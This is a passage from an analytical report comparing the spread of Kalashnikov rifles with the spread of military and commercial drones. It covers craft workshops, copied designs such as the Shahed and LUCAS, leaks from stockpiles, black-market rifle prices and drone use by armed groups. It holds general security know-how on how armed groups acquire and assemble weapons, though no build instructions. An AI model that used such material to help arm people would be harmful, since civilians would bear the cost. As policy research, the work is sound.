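Some copies came from family workshops. The best-known centre of this trade is Darra Adam Khel, a town in Pakistan's tribal belt near the Afghan border. Small Arms Survey's *Workshops and Factories* (2003) describes more than 3,000 father-and-son businesses there that made, traded or sold weapons. Until the 1980s the workshops made mostly repeating rifles. Then foreign governments sent large quantities of factory-made arms to the Afghan resistance, and from these the local smiths learned to repair and make a wider range of more lethal weapons, including Kalashnikovs.

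Quality varied widely. Methods were crude, and smiths often used substandard steel from local markets. Prices suggest that buyers valued rifles with foreign parts more highly. A Kalashnikov made entirely in Darra cost $80 to $100, while one assembled there with foreign components cost about four times as much, at $360 to $400. A Russian original cost $700 to $1,000.

Darra made roughly 20,000 weapons of all types a year. By the Survey's 2007 estimate, two average licensees produced about as many. The town's output was about a quarter of 1% of the 7.5 to 8 million firearms made worldwide each year. Even if every gun from Darra had been a military type, the town would have added only 2% to 4% to world output of military small arms. Its importance was local. Its customers included Afghan fighters, Kashmiri separatists and Islamist militants, as well as Pakistanis with firearm licences who wanted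 a lower price. Pakistani law did not forbid buying from the illegal makers.

Elsewhere, too, craft guns mattered most to people who could not get anything better. In the Philippines, which had about 3,000 gunsmiths in the city of Danao alone, street criminals used home-made guns that cost $6 to $20, while better-financed rebels such as Abu Sayyaf smuggled in automatic rifles. Gunsmiths in Ghana sold very well-made guns across West Africa, but these were pistols, shotguns and simpler rifles. In São Paulo, where tighter controls had made automatic weapons scarce, police raided a workshop in 2002 that was allegedly making about 50 sub-machine guns a month. The guns sold for around $2,500 each, more than double the legal market value.

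Workshops could therefore fill a gap in supply, but it was state factories, with or without licences, that spread the Kalashnikov around the world.

### Government copies of the Shahed

Russia's version of the Shahed began as licensed production. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026), a satellite-imagery study of the Alabuga site, reports that Iran agreed to provide advisers, training and production equipment. In March 2026, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Iran "gave licenses on production" and helped build two factories, according to EurAsian Times (2026).

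The know-how may now be spreading to North Korea. In November 2025, media outlets reported that 12,000 North Korean workers were being sent to the zone. CSIS cannot confirm their role in drone production, but it thinks it more likely than not that North Korean designers and engineers have at least visited the plant to study its methods. If so, North Korea could learn to make the drone from the people who build it. There is no public sign that anyone has asked Iran for permission.

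The clearest unlicensed copy is the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), an American one-way attack drone made by SpektreWorks in Arizona. US Central Command says openly that SpektreWorks modelled it on Iran's Shahed. Parsch (2025), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, thinks it most likely derives from the company's FLM 136, a target drone that imitates the Shahed so that air-defence crews can practise against it. Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, reported on 28 February that American forces had used LUCAS in combat for the first time, against Iran.

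That was only eight months after the Pentagon had shown the drone in public, according to Deccan Herald's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement*. Development took longer. TechSpot, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, notes that a Biden administration programme had selected LUCAS when it was still a mock-up. Even so, the United States went from a mock-up to a weapon in use within a few years, without help from the country that designed the original.

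The United States copied the Shahed mainly because its own industry had nothing similar at the price. Its copy, LUCAS, costs about $35,000. DroneXL (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, puts a Russian-made Shahed at $35,000 to $60,000. According to the same article, the American company Anduril had sold Taiwan 291 long-range Altius drones for over $1 million each, including training and support. The article also describes work on drones comparable to the Shahed in China, France and Britain. Some of these are more competitors than copies. The British SkyShark, for example, costs $50,000 to $65,000 and flies more than twice as fast as the Shahed.

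The Shahed may itself be a copy. Defence analysts told Reuters they believe it derives from Israel's Harpy, which China and Taiwan have also imitated. According to CSIS, its engine is a copy. Iran had earlier copied a Chinese copy of the American M16 rifle, and the United States later copied the Shahed to make its LUCAS drone. Hostility between the two countries did not prevent this copying and probably made it easier to justify, since neither government had any reason to respect the other's design rights.

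The US government owns the design rights to LUCAS, so it can have several companies build the drone. In March 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported plans for mass production. In November the robotics company Machina won a $9 million contract to prove that its robots can build LUCAS at remote locations (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). The contract covers only a demonstration, and the method may not work at scale. If it does, the Pentagon could set up production near a war in a fraction of the time the Soviet Union needed to equip a rifle plant, and could take the machines home afterwards.

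LUCAS is also gaining functions that the basic Shahed lacks. The Pentagon has chosen software from Shield AI, an American company, to let groups of the drones coordinate and adapt together, "based on warfighter input", as the company puts it in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026). A copied airframe can therefore carry more advanced software than the original did. This software would not in itself make LUCAS an autonomous weapon, because people can still choose the targets while the drones coordinate their flight.

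### Armed groups' workshops

The Houthis, the armed movement that controls north-western Yemen, have the most developed drone industry of any armed group described here. When they seized the capital in 2014, their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, according to the Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*. *Six Houthi drone warfare strategies* (2024), by the conflict-data organisation ACLED, dates their large-scale drone production to around 2018 and attributes it to Iranian technology transfers.

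Physical evidence from that year suggests a more modest capability. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, concluded in *Evolution of UAVs Employed by Houthi Forces in Yemen* that the Houthis seemed to get most of their drones from outside and had begun to make some parts of at least one type themselves. One drone that its investigators examined in July 2018 had a badly built frame, but its engine and internal components were mostly identical to those of factory-made Qasef-1 drones. The two accounts are compatible if "production" mostly meant assembly.

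The Houthis have since become better at it. XCEPT, a research programme on cross-border conflicts, reports that they now make many of their systems inside Yemen, and that this industry withstood major strikes by the United States, Israel and others in 2024 and 2025. But it still uses smuggled and imported components. *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, by Conflict Armament Research, describes more than 800 missile and drone components from shipments seized in the Red Sea in those two years, and interprets them as evidence of continuing supply from Iran.

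The resistance groups fighting Myanmar's military government started with much less outside help. They bought Chinese commercial drones and modified them to carry weapons. According to ACLED, they also added cameras for first-person flight, increased the weight the drones could carry and turned some into one-way attack drones. The New York Times' *Drones Changed This Civil War, and Linked Rebels to the World* (2024) describes a fighter in a leaf-walled workshop gluing together 3D-printed plastic panels, with electronics from Chinese agricultural drones laid out nearby.

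These drones helped the resistance win decisive battles in 2023, but the army soon copied the idea. The Star's *Learning from Myanmar's rebels, junta builds new Chinese drone fleet* (2024) reported that by June 2024 the army was using modified Chinese commercial drones. It could buy from the same manufacturers, so it did not need to reverse-engineer anything. The Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* found that the resistance was falling behind a government able to draw on Russian and Chinese technology, and that the resistance's many separate workshops and drone units made larger operations hard to coordinate.

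### Copied designs and bought parts

A producer that copies a design has to work out how to make each part, but one that assembles bought parts only has to make them work together. The gunsmiths of Darra did both. They could make an entire rifle from local steel and a better one with foreign components.

Drone workshops cannot make every part themselves. In Yemen and Myanmar they made the frames, which are the easy part, and took the electronics from other manufacturers' products. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. Ukrainian experts regularly find foreign microchips, processors and navigation modules in downed Shaheds, according to the Kyiv Independent. The developers of LUCAS copied the Shahed's general form but paired it with satellite links and control software from other American companies.

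The spread of drones therefore depends mainly on assembly. Copying a design matters most for long-range drones like the Shahed, and mainly to governments that have factories. It hardly matters for small drones, because the parts are on sale and how they fit together is no secret. The Survey found that complexity protected small arms designs from being copied. Almost any arms manufacturer could copy a rifle, but hardly any could copy a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile without the design owner's help. Small drones don't follow this pattern. They are more complex than rifles, but most of the complexity is inside components that builders can buy without understanding them. Terminal guidance, for example, is already sold as a module, NORDA's Underdog.

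An assembled drone can also come closer to factory quality than a hand-made rifle could, because its critical parts are factory-made. So workshops may matter more in the spread of drones than Darra did in the spread of the Kalashnikov. But they have to keep buying parts, because each replacement for a one-way attack drone needs a new set.

Myanmar gives some idea of how serious this dependence is. In DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*, the analyst Zachary Abuza said that Chinese export controls had slowed the resistance groups' purchases but not stopped them, partly because the groups had switched from buying complete drones to buying parts. ACLED data cited in the article showed that the groups' drone strikes had fallen sharply by mid-2025 after years of growth. ACLED attributed the fall to both the controls and the army's new jammers, so the effect of the controls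 alone is unclear.

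## Leaks from stockpiles, black-market prices and weapon lifetimes

An armed group that cannot make or buy a weapon may still get one from a government's stocks. Diversion occurs when a weapon passes from its authorised holder to an unauthorised one by theft, sale, capture or gift. It did much to spread the rifle, because a rifle that leaves an armoury can be used by one owner after another for decades. Small drones could supply a black market in the same way only if they stay usable long enough for people to collect, sell and resell them.

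### How rifles leave government hands

The biggest leaks happen when a state loses control of its depots, as Albania did in early 1997. The collapse of several pyramid schemes had wiped out some $1.5 billion of private savings. Mass protests then turned into the looting of army and police depots, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Albania (May 1997)*. Tirana Times reports the loss of an estimated 550,000 weapons and 839 million rounds of ammunition, as well as explosives. That is roughly one weapon for every six Albanians and 1,500 rounds for each weapon. Brown's *The Munitions Challenge in Albania* gives a higher figure of over 600,000 weapons.

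The depots were so full because the communist government had planned to arm the population against an invasion. StrategyPage's *Balkans* (2000), a brief news item, reports that the missing weapons were mostly AK-47s, pistols and machine guns, and that the authorities had recovered only about 20% of them. If so, nearly half a million were still missing three years later. There are no official statistics on their later use, but *Unburying guns from Albania's past*, from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research network based in Geneva, says they were probably used in the vast majority of Albania's organised-crime killings since 1997. It gives the example of a killing in Shkodra, more than 20 years after the looting, in which the attackers fired around 100 rounds from two Kalashnikov-style rifles.

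Libya's weapons travelled further. Opposition forces took over arms depots during the civil war that began in February 2011, and by April Algeria had reported its first seizure of weapons from Libya (NDU Press, 2017). In 2013 a United Nations group of experts found that illicit transfers from Libya had involved more than 12 countries. *UN: Libya arms traffic 'alarming'*, a news report on the findings, lists small arms, mines and portable air-defence systems among the weapons. Conflict Armament Research's *Investigating Cross-border Weapon Transfers in the Sahel* describes fieldwork on Gaddafi-era weapons in eight countries in 2015 and early 2016. In June 2026, 15 years after the war began, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said that looted Libyan weapons had resurfaced in Niger, Burkina Faso and Nigeria, BusinessDay reported.

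The collapse in Libya also opened a trade route. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC 2023) found that most firearms trafficked in the Sahel come from within Africa, and that traders in northern Mali appear to have been selling newly made AK-type rifles from Libya since 2019. Those rifles were made too recently to have come from the depots of Gaddafi, who fell in 2011.

Weapons also leak from depots while the state is intact. ADF's *Illegal Weapons Flowing Back Into Sahel* (2022) describes how jihadist groups stepped up attacks on army barracks in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger to seize weapons as demand for guns inside Libya rose. Corrupt officials and soldiers also sell weapons. Transparency International Defence & Security's *Transparency International Exposes Corruption's Hidden Role in Global Weapons Diversion* (2025) summarises an investigation of more than 400 cases of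 diversion in 70 countries, in which bribery, embezzlement and abuse of authority were important causes.

Some governments arm unauthorised users on purpose. *Weapons Compass* (Schroeder, Fedirko and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russian security forces in Ukraine have hidden arms caches for covert operations, armed proxy forces in the east and given weapons directly to civilians. Better locks and inventories can reduce theft, but they don't stop a government from deliberately supplying weapons to such users.

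### What a rifle costs on the black market

Nobody can count the rifles that change hands illegally, but journalists and researchers often learn what buyers pay. *Weaponomics* (Killicoat, 2007) was the first systematic attempt to collect and explain these prices. Its data consist of 326 prices, in US dollars, for purchases by buyers other than governments. They cover 115 countries and four five-year periods between 1986 and 2005. More than half come from a Norwegian archive of documents on the illicit small arms trade. The full data appear in Small Arms Survey's *What Price the Kalashnikov?*

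| Region | Average price | Lowest and highest | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | $156 | $12–$500 | 80 |
| Former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | $303 | $50–$1,200 | 55 |
| Americas | $520 | $25–$2,400 | 47 |
| Asia | $631 | $40–$6,000 | 81 |
| Middle East | $869 | $150–$3,000 | 29 |
| Western Europe | $927 | $225–$1,500 | 34 |

The published figures contain at least one mistake. Weighting the regional averages by their number of observations gives a world average of $495, but the chapter states $471, which matches the averages for the four periods. The Western European figure is the most doubtful. The chapter reports a standard deviation of $960 for it, but prices between $225 and $1,500 cannot have a standard deviation much above $640. The low African price is probably sound, because it comes from 80 observations in a fairly narrow range.

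Killicoat then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how each factor relates to price with the others held constant. Rifles cost more in countries that had effective governments, had higher incomes or were farther from Moscow. They cost less where borders were porous, where neighbouring countries spent more on their armed forces, and where past civil wars had killed a larger share of the population. Homicide rates, economic downturns, the share of young men in the population and the outbreak of a civil war had no clear effect.

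No data existed on how porous borders are, so Killicoat used location in Africa as a substitute. African countries have more neighbours on average (3.4, against 2.1 elsewhere) and a reputation for weaker border control. Rifles there were about $200 cheaper even after Killicoat allowed for income, government effectiveness, past wars and supply costs. Part of this very large discount could come from other things African countries share that the model leaves out, rather than from porous borders.

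The effect of neighbours' military spending is the study's most direct evidence on leaks. Small Arms Survey suggests that a government may secretly arm rebels next door, or that its weapons may cross the border after corrupt sales and raids on arsenals. Yet a country's own military spending had no clear effect on its own prices, which is odd if leaks matter, since a country's own arsenals are the nearest source of weapons. Perhaps countries that spend more on their forces also police the trade better, and this offsets the effect of leaks, but the data do not show whether that happens.

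Killicoat's best-known finding is that the collapse of the Soviet Union had no significant effect on Kalashnikov prices after controlling for other factors, although many people believe it flooded the world with cheap rifles. The average price was $402 in 1986–90 and $393 in 1991–95, then rose to $538 in the late 1990s. The proposed explanation is that rifles had always been easy to resell. Governments on both sides of the Cold War thought they were arming their allies, but the weapons regularly moved on to buyers of any allegiance, so the collapse did not create a new kind of supply.

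This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only one period, with 45 observations, comes before the Soviet collapse. Prices could also have stayed steady despite a large outflow of rifles if demand grew at the same time, as it may well have during the wars of the early 1990s. Still, the finding counts against the idea that the collapse alone armed the world's militias.

Killicoat also found that cheaper rifles are associated with a higher risk of civil war, and estimated that a 10% rise in the world price would lower the risk by about 0.5%. War can also make rifles cheaper, but the result held when Killicoat used several statistical techniques to separate the two effects. Controls that raised rifle prices by 10% would be a considerable achievement, but the effect is so small that they would prevent few wars.

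The data have other limits. Countries that had been at war, or were near a war, supply a disproportionate share of the observations. Reporters may prefer to write about extreme prices. About 92% of the rifles were second-hand, in unknown condition, and the records do not separate legal from illegal sales or single rifles from bulk orders. Reassuringly, in the 22 cases with several reports for the same country and period, the prices differed by less than 30% on average.

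Prices can also move much faster than five-year averages show. In Iraq, a Kalashnikov cost $80 to $150 before the 2003 invasion. After the army's defeat, would-be dealers seized its stocks and the price fell to between $50 and $80. By 2006, Iraqis were buying rifles for security, crime and war, and a basic model cost $400 to $800. The chapter gives no later prices, so the study is no guide to what a rifle costs now.

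A similar index for small drones would be less informative. Small Arms Survey estimated that an AK copy cost about $40 to make in China, and much of the rest of the street price paid for getting the rifle past laws and borders. Small drones face fewer such barriers. *Crime by Drone* (Ginn and Goodwin, 2025) describes how criminals can order batteries, motors and autopilots online. A criminal who can do this gains little by buying a stolen drone, so a black market makes sense mainly for things that ordinary shops do not sell, such as munitions, military guidance modules and complete long-range drones.

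### How many weapons stay in circulation

The number of weapons that could leak depends on output and on how long each weapon lasts. When yearly losses equal yearly output, the number in existence is yearly output multiplied by average lifetime. The table applies this formula, using assumed lifetimes throughout, to a million AK-type rifles a year, which is the Russian estimate, and to the 4.5 million drones forecast for Ukraine in 2025.

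| Weapon | Yearly output | Assumed average life | Number in existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK-type rifle | 1 million | 20 years | 20 million |
| AK-type rifle | 1 million | 50 years | 50 million |
| Small drone | 4.5 million | 2 weeks | about 170,000 |
| Small drone | 4.5 million | 2 months | 750,000 |
| Small drone | 4.5 million | 1 year | 4.5 million |

The 50-year figure is generous, because Small Arms Survey gives a rifle's life expectancy as "up to 50 years" and the average should be shorter. To allow for wear, Killicoat's price model reduced the weight of past wars by 5% a year. If 5% of rifles disappear every year, the average life is 20 years, and about 8% of the rifles are still in use after 50. But the Survey also estimated in 2007 that 50 to 100 million Kalashnikovs existed, which fits the longer life better. The upper end of that range is hard to believe because it exceeds the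 conservative count of 76 million rifles made by 2015.

The average drone would have to last almost four and a half years to match even the lower rifle total in the table, and 11 years to match the higher one.

The steady-state formula suits drones better than rifles, even though drone output has grown fast, because when a weapon lasts two months, the number in existence adjusts to a change in output within months. The number of rifles takes decades to adjust, and the rifles now in circulation still reflect what communist planners ordered in the 1960s and 1970s.

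The formula is least reliable at the end of a war, when diversion matters most. Most drones last only a short time because soldiers use them up. When the fighting stops, the drones left in depots stay there until they decay or somebody takes them. A stock of 750,000 drones would be larger than the whole arsenal that Albanians looted in 1997, but it would be much less useful to its new owners, because a one-way attack drone works only once, while a rifle can fire thousands of rounds.

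Reserves built up in peacetime could also leak. Suppose an army bought 500,000 small drones a year as a reserve and discarded each after three years. It would eventually hold 1.5 million and have to dispose of 500,000 a year, which a dishonest official could sell as scrap. No army is known to hold such a reserve, but one that expects a war like Ukraine's has good reason to want it.

### How long a drone lasts

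The two-month assumption depends on four causes of loss: use, wear, decay in storage and obsolescence. Use matters most in Ukraine. In November 2025 the Republic of Agora (2025), a site that republishes policy papers, carried an assessment that Ukraine was unlikely to have surplus drones soon. Few drones are therefore left for thieves to steal.

Wear and decay matter more to armed groups with small stocks. Niccola Milnes, a specialist in uncrewed aircraft, told a security conference in Morocco that armed groups have a serious inventory problem (Le Point, *Conflits au Sahel*, 2026). Milnes said the groups have no flight simulators, so their pilots learn on real drones and inevitably lose some. Heat and sand damage the others, and lithium-ion batteries fail. Drones lost in training or in action are hard to replace.

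This is a major difference from the rifle, which a group can use for training every day and still take into battle. It also qualifies the point about open sale. A gang in a European city may easily order parts online, but a group in the desert needs couriers, money and a supplier willing to deal with it. A captured or stolen drone is therefore worth having for such a group, even if shops elsewhere sell the same model cheaply.

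Obsolescence is harder to measure. Ginn and Goodwin describe electronic warfare in Ukraine as changing in real time, so a drone may be useless at the front before it is unpacked. But obsolescence depends on the enemy, as the Gerans in Mali showed. The same drone could be useful for a few weeks in eastern Ukraine and for several years, until its battery fails, in a place with weak defences. A black market would move drones from places like eastern Ukraine to places where they stay useful longer.

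Owners can renew a drone part by part, which they cannot do with most weapons. Ginn, in a 2026 article on drones and arms control, notes that the airframe, flight controller, communications module, payload and software can each be replaced independently. A new battery or radio may bring an old drone back into service, so the real limit is often the supply of parts. The software does not wear out, and each copy is as good as the original. Stock arithmetic therefore does not apply to terminal guidance software once a group has a working copy and hardware to run it on.

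Two months is a reasonable guess for the life of a small drone in an intense war, but much too short for one in storage. Even if stored drones lasted a few years, they would be far less durable than rifles. A single leak like Albania's would supply drones to criminals and armed groups for a few years at most, whereas the rifles from Albania are still being used to kill people.

### What has leaked from the war in Ukraine

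Ukraine is a good place to look for diversion because it has received and captured enormous quantities of weapons since 2022. Most of the evidence concerns guns and grenades. According to GI-TOC findings reported by Euromaidan Press (2024), individual opportunists made most of the illegal sales, the weapons were overwhelmingly Soviet or Russian models, and there was no evidence that weapons were flowing into the rest of Europe.

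The picture had not changed much by the end of 2025, although police in Ukraine were seizing more weapons. AFP's *'No proof' of mass diversion of Ukraine arms to criminals* (2025), which summarises the study by Schroeder and colleagues, reports that firearms seizures rose by over 60% between the three years before the invasion and the three years after it. Seizures of grenades, rocket launchers and mines more than doubled, but Western grenades, rockets and portable missiles made up only a small share of the total. Unregistered weapons that Ukrainian soldiers had captured mostly stayed near the front. Schroeder and colleagues examined several allegations of trafficking abroad and judged them "erroneous, unsubstantiated, or exaggerated".

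The study also found that in 70% of seizures from illegal arms sellers, at least some of the weapons came from abandoned or hidden caches near the front or in areas that Ukraine had retaken. The sellers got their weapons more from battlefields than from Ukrainian depots. Scavengers will find fewer usable one-way attack drones than rifles on a battlefield, because these drones are destroyed when they strike.

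Claims about drones have a poor record. Early in the war, the Russian broadcaster RT said it had found darknet markets offering American Switchblade attack drones. BBC journalists investigated and found a person impersonating a Ukrainian and photographs that could have been older than the supposed sale, according to RUSI's *Weapons Trafficking in Ukraine*. According to UN News (2025), UNODC had no evidence in July 2025 that drones were being used outside a military context in Ukraine, but it warned that civilian drones and 3D-printed parts made for the front could create new illicit markets.

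The most serious official warning came a year later from Maurizio de Lucia, the chief prosecutor of Palermo. On 28 July 2026 he told the Italian parliament's anti-mafia commission that the war in Ukraine was producing new types of weapon, that not all of them went to the fighting, and that a kind of black market had emerged which interested criminal organisations across Europe. He said investigators had "signals" that Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian mafia, had tried to buy drones that drop mines. He added that Italy was not prepared to defend itself against these drones and did not know what the mafia wanted them for (LiveSicilia, *De Lucia “Cosa nostra cerca armi da guerra e droni lanciamine”*, 2026). The information came from state witnesses, according to bne IntelliNews' *Italy's mafia seeking drones from Ukraine war black market, prosecutor says* (2026).

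De Lucia reported no completed purchase and no captured drone. The evidence about rifles was much firmer. Investigators had found traces of AK-47s in use around Palermo, and criminals in Agrigento routinely used them to intimidate shopkeepers. The guns and explosives recovered had come through Salento, in the heel of Italy, and probably originated in the Balkans. The Sicilian mafia was apparently still getting more weapons from the Yugoslav wars, three decades later, than from the war in Ukraine.

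Media outlets soon made more of the warning than de Lucia had. Russian media turned it into a story about the mafia buying drones meant for Ukraine, according to StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site. Il Fatto Quotidiano, an Italian newspaper, connected it with 800,000 weapons missing in Ukraine. That number comes from a public Ukrainian register of 780,465 entries, mainly rifles, hunting guns and pistols. Of these, 94% are losses, including weapons destroyed in combat or left in occupied territory, and 6%, or about 47,000, are thefts.

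StopFake overcorrected when it said that de Lucia had meant only drones "of the type used" in Ukraine. In the Italian text, de Lucia links the attempted purchases to a black market created by the war. StopFake also objected, more convincingly, that drones that drop munitions are often adapted commercial aircraft, which anyone can buy. If Cosa Nostra wanted drones of that kind, the mines would be scarcer than the drones.

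Ginn makes the boldest claim, that drones diverted from the war are now widely available to European criminals and increasingly turn up in seizures. The article's only example of drones from Ukraine is de Lucia's warning. Ginn describes it as mafia groups adding drones to their stocks, but de Lucia spoke of attempts to buy them. Some diversion has probably happened, given how many people handle drones in Ukraine, but the public evidence does not show a regular trade.

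Knowledge may be leaving armies faster than equipment. Ginn and Goodwin cite October 2025 reports that a Mexican cartel had sent a member to join Ukraine's International Legion and learn to fly FPV drones. They also report that Mexican criminals already had fibre-optic drones, a recent battlefield invention; neither case required stealing a drone from an army.

The history of rifles suggests that the greater danger comes after the fighting. *Peace and Proliferation* (Galeotti and Arutunyan, 2023) describes how weapons pile up during wars, often outside state control, and flow to criminals and insurgents when the wars end. Killicoat's price data fit this pattern. On average, rifle prices rose when a civil war began and fell once it was over, and the surplus kept rifles cheap across the region. Schroeder and colleagues likewise warn that a change in the course of the war could increase diversion.

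A ceasefire in Ukraine would for the first time leave large numbers of drones with no immediate use, along with pilots and technicians looking for work. Thefts during the final months of fighting would be hard to detect, because a unit that loses drones every day can report a stolen one as lost in action.

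## What armed groups have acquired so far

Armed groups had drones long before any surplus from Ukraine could reach them. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in an attack in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026 Briefing* (2026) counts 565 armed groups between 2018 and 2025, but that total includes national militaries, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. Both counts include groups that used drones in only one attack, so many of these groups may have done little more than experiment.

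### Islamic State and the Houthis

Hezbollah, in Lebanon, was the first insurgent group known to have a drone programme. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) attributes the programme to Iranian support and notes surveillance flights over Israel as early as 2004. Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, had no such patron. It bought consumer quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) and used drones to scout Syria's Tabqa air base before capturing it in 2014. It later fitted drones with mechanisms that released grenades, mortar shells and home-made bombs.

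At its peak, Islamic State carried out at least 60 to 100 drone bombings a month. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, recalled that the group once flew 70 drones in 24 hours during the battle for Mosul in early 2017. The US Treasury later named one front company involved in over $500,000 of drone-related purchases in half a year. The group could operate on this scale partly because it held cities with workshops and universities, and it lost that advantage when it lost the cities.

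The Houthis have acquired the longest-range drones of any armed group, with designs, parts and training from Iran. They have had long-range drones since about 2018. On 17 January 2022 they attacked Abu Dhabi's airport with both ballistic missiles and Samad-3 drones, according to BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups*. In July 2024 one of their drones hit Tel Aviv. Between November 2023 and January 2025 they also attacked more than 100 merchant ships with missiles or drones.

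### Myanmar, Mexico and Brazil

Myanmar's resistance began using armed drones within a year of the February 2021 coup. The first use reported by ACLED was in December 2021, in Pale township, Sagaing region. By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded over 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups at more than 600 places. That is about 50 a month, somewhat below Islamic State's peak, but the resistance kept it up for more than three years.

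*The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, ranks Myanmar among the countries where armed groups use drones most. It attributes the rapid adoption to commercial parts, open-source knowledge, improvised production and networks for sharing lessons between groups. None of these requires a state sponsor. The groups have since struggled to replace their losses. ZMINA's *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* reports that a drone that once cost $500 to build now costs $6,000, and that the groups cannot even buy batteries.

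Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose just as steeply, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). There were 5 in 2020, 107 the next year and 233 the year after that, and the first half of 2023 alone brought 260. The increase of about twentyfold in 2021 came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so that war cannot have started the trend. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has a dedicated drone unit that watches and attacks rival gangs, according to Solace Global's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025). The cartels rely on adapted commercial drones, and there is no sign that a government supplied them.

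Brazilian gangs have used drones in a similar way, though fewer cases are documented. In October 2025, police in Rio de Janeiro said the Comando Vermelho gang had dropped explosives from drones on officers during a large raid.

### The Sahel

The Sahel is the best-documented recent case. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, a Reuters investigation (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), uses previously unpublished ACLED data to trace insurgents' drone attacks there from the start. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, carried out its first drone attack in September 2023, when a quadcopter dropped two home-made bombs on a rival militia in central Mali. Neither bomb exploded, and nobody was hurt.

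By mid-November 2026, JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks and the Tuareg-led separatists, now called the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), had carried out 48. The two groups' attacks spanned four West African countries. JNIM has mostly used drones to drop bombs, but analysts told Reuters that it made more one-way attacks in 2026.

Most of JNIM's drone attacks are very recent. *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* (Okafor, 2026), a BBC report of 9 February, gave ACLED's count as at least 69 since 2023. If the two counts are comparable, JNIM went from between two and three attacks a month to about 13. Some of the increase may come from older incidents that ACLED added later, but probably not most of it. *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (The Guardian, 2026) already put JNIM's total above 100 in March.

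The separatists started later, with more advanced equipment. After a course from Ukrainian trainers, their drone team first used one-way attack drones in July 2024, in the battle for the border town of Tinzaouaten. By October 2025 they had FPV drones, long-range vertical-takeoff drones and fibre-optic drones, according to Lawfare. Fibre-optic drones had become common in Ukraine only about a year earlier.

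In April 2026 JNIM and the FLA attacked the Malian army and its Russian backers at the same time. ADF describes armed drones used alongside ground fighters against outposts, airports and other strategic sites across the country. In the attackers' videos, one quadcopter dives onto a Russian military vehicle, and a strike on an airfield narrowly misses a jet but hits three men identified as Russians. The FLA said it had retaken the city of Kidal. The two groups had gone from two duds to a coordinated offensive in under three years, though the videos show only what the groups chose to publish and cannot show how much of the success was due to drones.

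JNIM has continued to combine drones with infantry. It claimed an ambush near Niono on 28 September 2026 in which drones struck a convoy of Malian and Russian troops before fighters attacked on the ground. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) reports that at least four Russians died.

Whether a state supplied any of this depends partly on whether training counts as supply. Reuters could not establish where the groups got their drones, but experts told its reporters that they were commercial models, smuggled into the desert and refitted. Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports armed groups in the region, although the FLA's spokesman described the training. Reuters could not determine whether JNIM had benefited from it through its ally, the FLA. In ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026), Don Rassler, who studies how terrorist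 groups innovate, called the African jihadists' progress "mostly homegrown" and said that they could learn about Ukraine from YouTube and Instagram.

Islamic State's affiliates have used drones less than some other armed groups. Its West Africa Province has used attack drones 15 times since 2024, mostly against Nigeria's military, although Islamic State has sent trainers to the region.

### What event counts miss

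ACLED counts events, so JNIM's two duds of September 2023 count as a drone attack, just as a strike that destroys a fuel depot does. The number of weapons used can also be far larger than the number of events. According to Grey Dynamics' *Myanmar's Killer Drone Fleet*, militias in Myanmar reportedly dropped over 25,000 bombs on military facilities in October and November 2023. That figure may be exaggerated, but it is about 12 times the number of resistance strikes ACLED recorded over three and a half years.

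Many attacks also go unrecorded. The Guardian reported that in Colombia, ACLED counted 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333. The ministry hears from its own units about incidents that never reach the press, though it may also define an attack more broadly. Both counts rise steeply, so they are more reliable for the trend than for the number of attacks. Mexico has a similar gap. Solace Global cites Mexican media reports that the authorities dismantle up to eight explosive drones a day in the state of Michoacán. Even two a day would be over 700 a year, more than the annual rate of cartel attacks in the 2023 count.

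Attack counts also leave out surveillance, which may matter more. Experts think JNIM probably used drones to watch for fuel trucks trying to break its blockade of Bamako, Mali's capital, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*. A drone that finds a convoy for an ambush can do more damage than one that drops a grenade, but the attack will probably be recorded as an ordinary ambush.

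It is sometimes unclear whether an attack involved drones. When Islamic State fighters attacked the airport at Niamey, Niger's capital, on 29 January 2026, some reports described mortars and rocket-propelled grenades and others described drones. Serwat, an ACLED analyst, left the question open, but ADF later stated as fact that the attackers used nearly a dozen armed drones.

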